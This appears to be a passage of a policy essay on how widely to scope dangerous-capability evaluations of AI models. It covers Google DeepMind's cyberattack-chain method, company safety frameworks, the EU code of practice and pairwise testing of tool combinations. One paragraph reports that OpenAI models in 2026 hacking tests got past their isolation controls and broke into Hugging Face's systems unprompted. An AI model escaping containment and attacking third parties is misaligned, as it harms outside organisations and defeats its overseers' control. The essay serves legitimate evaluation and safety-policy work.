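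This argument is strong for biology, and for cyberattacks that could spread as widely as the worst computer worms. It is weak for fraud, election fakes and sexual images, where assessors have plenty of cases to study. Even in biology, it justifies attention to pandemics, but not to chatbots in particular. Governments might do more good by spending the money on screening DNA orders. The forecasts are guesses, so an assessor who relies on them should show how the conclusion changes if they are wrong.

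**Leading models may be the easiest thing to control.** Few companies can train them, and those companies can restrict access, watch for misuse and close accounts. Nobody can withdraw the public hacking tools that GTG-1002 used. Controlling the models may therefore make sense even if they are not the bottleneck, as long as attackers have no good substitute.

For attacks on well-defended networks, this defence largely holds. Only the newest OpenAI models got through AISI's hardest network, so restricting them could make a difference. But a company loses that control if it publishes its model. As Kapoor and colleagues note, a developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded or, by default, monitor how they use them. The defence also fails where an older model, or no model, would do. Banks can stop fraudulent payments, and app stores can remove nudification apps, whichever model the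 offender used. In biology, controls on the model are useful, but so are controls elsewhere, such as at DNA suppliers.

**Rare abilities soon become common.** Testing the leading model shows what cheaper ones may be able to do later. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, open models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability. Within about a year of GTG-1002's campaign, attackers could download frameworks like the one it had built. Deepfakes were also once a specialist's technique and have since become common.

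This defence applies more widely than the other two, but it supports testing leading models early, not focusing on them permanently. SB 53's findings state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. New York's decision to leave out distilled models is harder to defend on these grounds, because distillation is one way a rare ability becomes common.

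The value of a warning also depends on how quickly people can act on it. Four to seven months may be enough to fix a newly discovered flaw in widely used software, but it is probably too little time to replace a hospital's old computers or to pass and implement a law on DNA screening.

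## How widely to scope a capability evaluation

A test of a leading model gives early warning only of the dangers it covers. Written questions about computer networks will not show whether a model can break into one, and a trial with novices will not show how much a chatbot helps a virologist. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much to include besides the model. A wider test usually resembles real misuse more closely, but it costs more and takes longer.

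### Five scopes

| What evaluators study | What it measures | What it misses | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Knowledge and quality of advice | What the model can do with tools, and whether people can follow its advice | Anyone with access to the model |
| The model with tools and scaffolding | Tasks it can complete by itself | Human attackers, and steps away from a computer | Developers, specialist companies, public institutes |
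| People with and without the model | Uplift | Kinds of people who did not take part, and newer models | Groups that can recruit and supervise volunteers |
| A whole sequence, with other tools and defences | Whether a combination reaches the end, and where it fails | Combinations that nobody chose to test | Public institutes, or several companies together |
| Actual misuse | What people try to do | Misuse that nobody detects, and anything before release | Companies that run AI services, police, banks |

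Most published work falls into the first three rows. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual kinds of cybersecurity evaluation. Knowledge tests examine the model alone, capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges usually give it tools, and uplift studies involve people. In forecasting studies, experts estimate how a model would affect real attacks, which assesses a whole sequence without running it. The list does not include monitoring, although the researchers used monitoring data to choose their own tests.

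Evaluations vary widely in cost. Putting the same written questions to every new model costs little more than running the model. Testing a model with tools costs more, mainly because someone has to build a realistic setting, but after that a run can cost a few hundred dollars. The Active Site laboratory trial cost nearly $2 million. Having experts make estimates for a whole sequence, as SaferAI did, costs somewhere in between.

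Monitoring has to continue for as long as people use the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored. A simple detector checks every token and passes anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. Monitoring customers might cost less, since most of them ask for nothing suspicious, but it means examining private conversations.

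Realistic tests can be dangerous. During internal hacking evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Afterwards, OpenAI temporarily stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. An evaluator who wants a realistic network therefore also needs strong isolation. In biology, nobody can responsibly run the whole sequence of steps, so trials use harmless substitutes and leave out the last steps.

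A wide test can also be hard to interpret, because when a model, several tools and a person complete a task together, the result does not show what the model contributed. To find that out, the evaluator has to repeat the sequence with an older model, or with none. AISI's comparison of older and newer OpenAI models on its hardest network is informative because it provides such a baseline.

The best scope depends on the decision. A company that must decide within weeks whether to release a model cannot wait for a laboratory trial, so testing the model with good tools is probably the best it can do. A government choosing between restricting models and screening DNA orders needs to study the whole sequence of steps, because testing the model cannot show how well the screening works.

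### Google DeepMind's attack chains

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind made one of the most systematic attempts to choose tests by studying real attacks. They complained that existing evaluations measured separate skills and gave defenders little to act on. For example, a high score on a puzzle about taking software apart does not help a company decide what to protect.

They thought the main danger was that AI would make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They proposed to track this in the way statisticians track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries. The method has four stages:

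1. **Choose the attacks.** The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, together with broader records of cyber incidents. They picked seven types of attack that were common, serious and likely to benefit from AI. These were phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a website with traffic), interception of communications, zero-day attacks and two common ways of attacking websites.
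2. **Find the costly stages.** They studied detailed timelines of breaches from the security company Mandiant, and asked experts how much each stage of some historical attacks had cost relative to the others.
3. **Choose tests for those stages.** They selected 50 challenges from the company Pattern Labs. The challenges were not public, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
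4. **Score the savings.** The score would combine measures such as how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the challenges, allowing it 30 commands for each. It solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. Many failures came from simple mistakes in typing commands, or from trying small variations of an idea that did not work. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

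The model succeeded on 40% of the challenges about staying hidden, 30% about developing malware, 11% about gathering information and 6% about exploiting flaws. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to the 11 of 50. If those counts are right, one more success would have doubled either of the two lowest scores. Even so, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues reasonably argued that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected skills at which the model was already better.

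The approach has some weaknesses. Choosing attacks that are likely to benefit from AI makes it less surprising to find that AI could help with them. The 12,000 records show where people tried to use AI, which may not be where their attacks usually failed. The search for bottlenecks therefore depends more on Mandiant's timelines and the experts. Some of the seven types are single techniques that can form part of another type. For example, the researchers list Stuxnet as a zero-day attack, but it was also a computer worm, which they count as malware.

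The last stage is the least developed. The published results are success rates and a chart of where AI might reduce costs, with no measured savings in time or money. The method covers attacks from start to finish, but most of the challenges test one part at a time, while some use simulated networks that require several skills at once.

Later work has taken up parts of the idea. SaferAI's risk models also start from typical attacks, but use probabilities estimated by experts instead of test scores. AISI's simulated networks are more realistic than most of the 50 challenges. Google DeepMind's own 2026 safety framework uses uplift and expected harm for its cyber threshold, not a cost score.

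The pattern of skills has also changed. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra did far better at finding and exploiting flaws than at evasion. Gemini's weakest skill in early 2025 was among a leading model's strongest in 2026, although the challenges were different, so the results are not directly comparable. An evaluator who still used the 2025 results to decide what to test would focus on the wrong skills.

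### What company frameworks and the EU code require

Leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do when a model has them. These frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The companies use three kinds of threshold: an ability (the model can do something), an uplift (the model helps people do something) and an outcome (the expected harm rises by some amount). An ability is the easiest to test, and an outcome is the closest to what people care about.

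OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) judges biological risk by uplift. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For cyberattacks, the framework judges ability instead, and a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.

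Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines uplift and outcome. A model meets the biology or cyberattack threshold if it would help people enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is close to what an assessor would ideally want to know, but no test measures expected harm directly, so the company has to infer it using ability tests and judgement.

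Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training, and the second covers models that could replace scarce specialists for a well-funded team. The policy's main table has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic has published more than most companies about attackers who used its models. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company has separate rules for other misuse.

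| Framework | Biology threshold | Cyber threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Uplift for novices; at the higher level, uplift for experts or work without human help | Ability | Tools available in 2021, for the novice threshold |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Uplift and expected harm | Uplift and expected harm | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Uplift for people with basic training; replacement of scarce experts | None in the main table | Best AI models of 2023, for the expert threshold |

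The fixed comparisons in the last column prevent small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed from one model to the next.

The problem returns when the companies decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs, because they consider what rivals have released. Google DeepMind reasons that its model probably adds little risk if equally capable public models have few protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to say so publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer.

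These conditions help, but several companies that each stay slightly ahead of the least careful one could still end up with weak safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These commitments protect better against a gradual weakening of safeguards, though admitting a risk does not reduce it. Anthropic's original policy was stricter. GovAI notes that it committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, whatever other developers did.

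All three frameworks therefore consider other available tools, but mainly as substitutes that reduce the risk the model adds. They give less coverage to tools that can complement the model and make it more dangerous. OpenAI does test its models with the best scaffolding available, and its higher biology threshold covers a model connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model.

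None of the thresholds mentions using one company's model together with another's. Jones and colleagues found that testing models one by one is inadequate, because people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe on its own.

OpenAI's cyber threshold has also become slightly ambiguous about whether it covers a model with tools. Part of the 2025 definition of "Critical" refers to a "tool-augmented model", while OpenAI's September 2026 account of its preparations for Astra says only "the model". This may just be shorthand, but a model with good tools can do much more than one without them. The company said in August that it would revise the framework, and it could clarify this then.

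In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The objection is strong for combinations of ordinary tools, because their effects are often hard to measure in advance. However, OpenAI has a second list of risks that it studies but does not yet have good tests for.

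The severity requirement excludes much more. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Arup fraud and the sexual images on X fall far below that threshold. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Monitoring is therefore the main way to assess most of the harms that have already happened. This makes sense when there are many cases, provided the company looks beyond its own product.

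The EU's code is broader but less precise. Providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code's safety and security chapter mainly covers the Act's four duties for providers of the most advanced models. The Act usually identifies those models by their training compute, a rough stand-in for ability.

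The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats model evaluation as one part of a risk assessment that continues throughout a model's life. Companies that sign it must often use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The relevant chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, but it includes a principle of assessing and reducing risks in context. Two companies could probably satisfy that principle with quite different sets of tools, so it does not settle how broad an evaluation should be. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

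### Too many combinations

Perhaps companies avoid promising to test combinations because there are far too many. Take an abstract task with six steps and five candidate tools for each step. Choosing one tool for every step gives:

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625 possible sequences

Testing each tool by itself at each step takes far fewer tests:

6 steps × 5 tools = 30 step-and-tool pairs

If every test took an hour, an evaluator could finish the 30 pairs within a working week. The 15,625 sequences, run one after another day and night, would take about 21 months. The real difference would be larger, because testing a whole sequence takes longer than testing a single step.

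If the steps are independent, the evaluator loses nothing by testing only the pairs, because the best sequence simply uses the best tool at each step. But tools often affect one another, and tests of separate steps can miss this in several ways:

- **Hand-offs.** Suppose two tools each succeed 80% of the time, but the second cannot read what the first produces. Multiplying predicts a 64% chance of completing both steps, when the real chance is zero. The opposite can also happen. A tool that succeeds 30% of the time alone might succeed 90% of the time with good notes from the previous tool.
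- **Delayed errors.** A tool may seem to finish a step but leave a mistake that ruins a later one, as wrong choices of DNA did in the Active Site trial.
- **Two tools at one step.** One tool can check another's work. Even the 15,625 sequences leave this out, because they allow only one tool per step.
- **Speed and volume.** Software that connects the steps can run many attempts at once, as GTG-1002's did. Tests of single steps do not show how many attempts an attacker could make.

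An evaluator can catch many of these interactions without testing every sequence. With five tools for each of the six steps, there are 15 pairs of steps and 25 ways to choose tools for each pair, which makes 375 combinations of two tools. Each full sequence contains 15 of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 25 sequences, and a set of 25 that does so exists. Software engineers use the same method, called pairwise testing, to find settings that cause problems together.

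The 25 runs would include each combination of two tools only once, so one unlucky failure could be misleading. If a sequence fails at the second step, the later steps also go untested unless the evaluator repairs the damage and continues. Some effects may need three particular tools, and the runs would not include every combination of three. Still, 25 runs are so many fewer than the 15,625 needed to test every combination that the impracticality of testing them all is a poor reason to test none.

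### Choosing what to test

Evaluators could reduce the work further by testing only the likely bottlenecks, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues proposed. With two bottlenecks and five tools for each, ten single-step tests would be enough, or 25 if the evaluator also wanted to try every pairing. This works well when experts agree on which step is hardest, as they largely do for destructive computer worms.

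Concentrating on one step works less well when a tool helps a little with every step, as in the abstract example with steps A to E. The bottleneck can also move, as it may have between the 2025 and 2026 hacking tests. An evaluator who concentrates on one step should therefore run the whole sequence occasionally to check that this step is still the bottleneck.

Shared incident data would show which combinations attackers use, probably a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Google could analyse 12,000 cases because it runs both a popular AI service and a large security business. Few universities or smaller developers have anything similar. Even a large company sees only part of an attack that uses several services, as the Mexican breach did.

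Developers already have to report some serious incidents to governments. Those reports will help evaluators only if the authorities pass on enough detail to design a test, which companies may resist for commercial or legal reasons. OpenAI supports using the lessons of incidents with AI agents to improve security, and its own break-in at Hugging Face is one that other developers needed to know about. But incident data cover only past events, so they are most useful for fraud and cyberattacks and least useful for biology, where there are no known AI-assisted attacks.

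Public institutes are best placed to test several companies' models together, because they have no product to protect and can warn the companies concerned without publishing the combinations that work. AISI has shown that a public body can build demanding tests and publish embarrassing results. But it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and it cannot test every new model.

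OpenAI wants governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. It has also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They should learn more than outsiders normally can, but working inside one company does not give them access to a rival's unreleased models. The arrangement is therefore a poor substitute for a public institute when the danger comes from using both companies' models together.

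The remaining proposal is to retest when the surrounding tools change. A model that was fairly harmless at its release can become more dangerous when someone publishes a good hacking framework, even if its developer has changed nothing. Retesting takes little work if the evaluator has kept the earlier results. In the abstract task, a new tool for one step adds 3,125 possible sequences but only one new step-and-tool pair. After testing that pair, the evaluator could run the whole sequence a few times to see whether the new tool works well with the old ones.

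Company frameworks cover the scope of capability evaluations unevenly. Google DeepMind decides whether a later version of a model needs a full assessment based on how much it has improved, though it may also update its risk assessments after incidents. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, watches for better scaffolding and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model.

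A fixed schedule like Anthropic's seems the most reliable, because nobody has to notice an important new tool before the review begins. Always including a test with the latest public tools would make the review better still. Retesting would be useful even for a downloadable model that its developer can no longer withdraw, because defenders would learn what they now face and other developers would learn what might happen if they released something similar.
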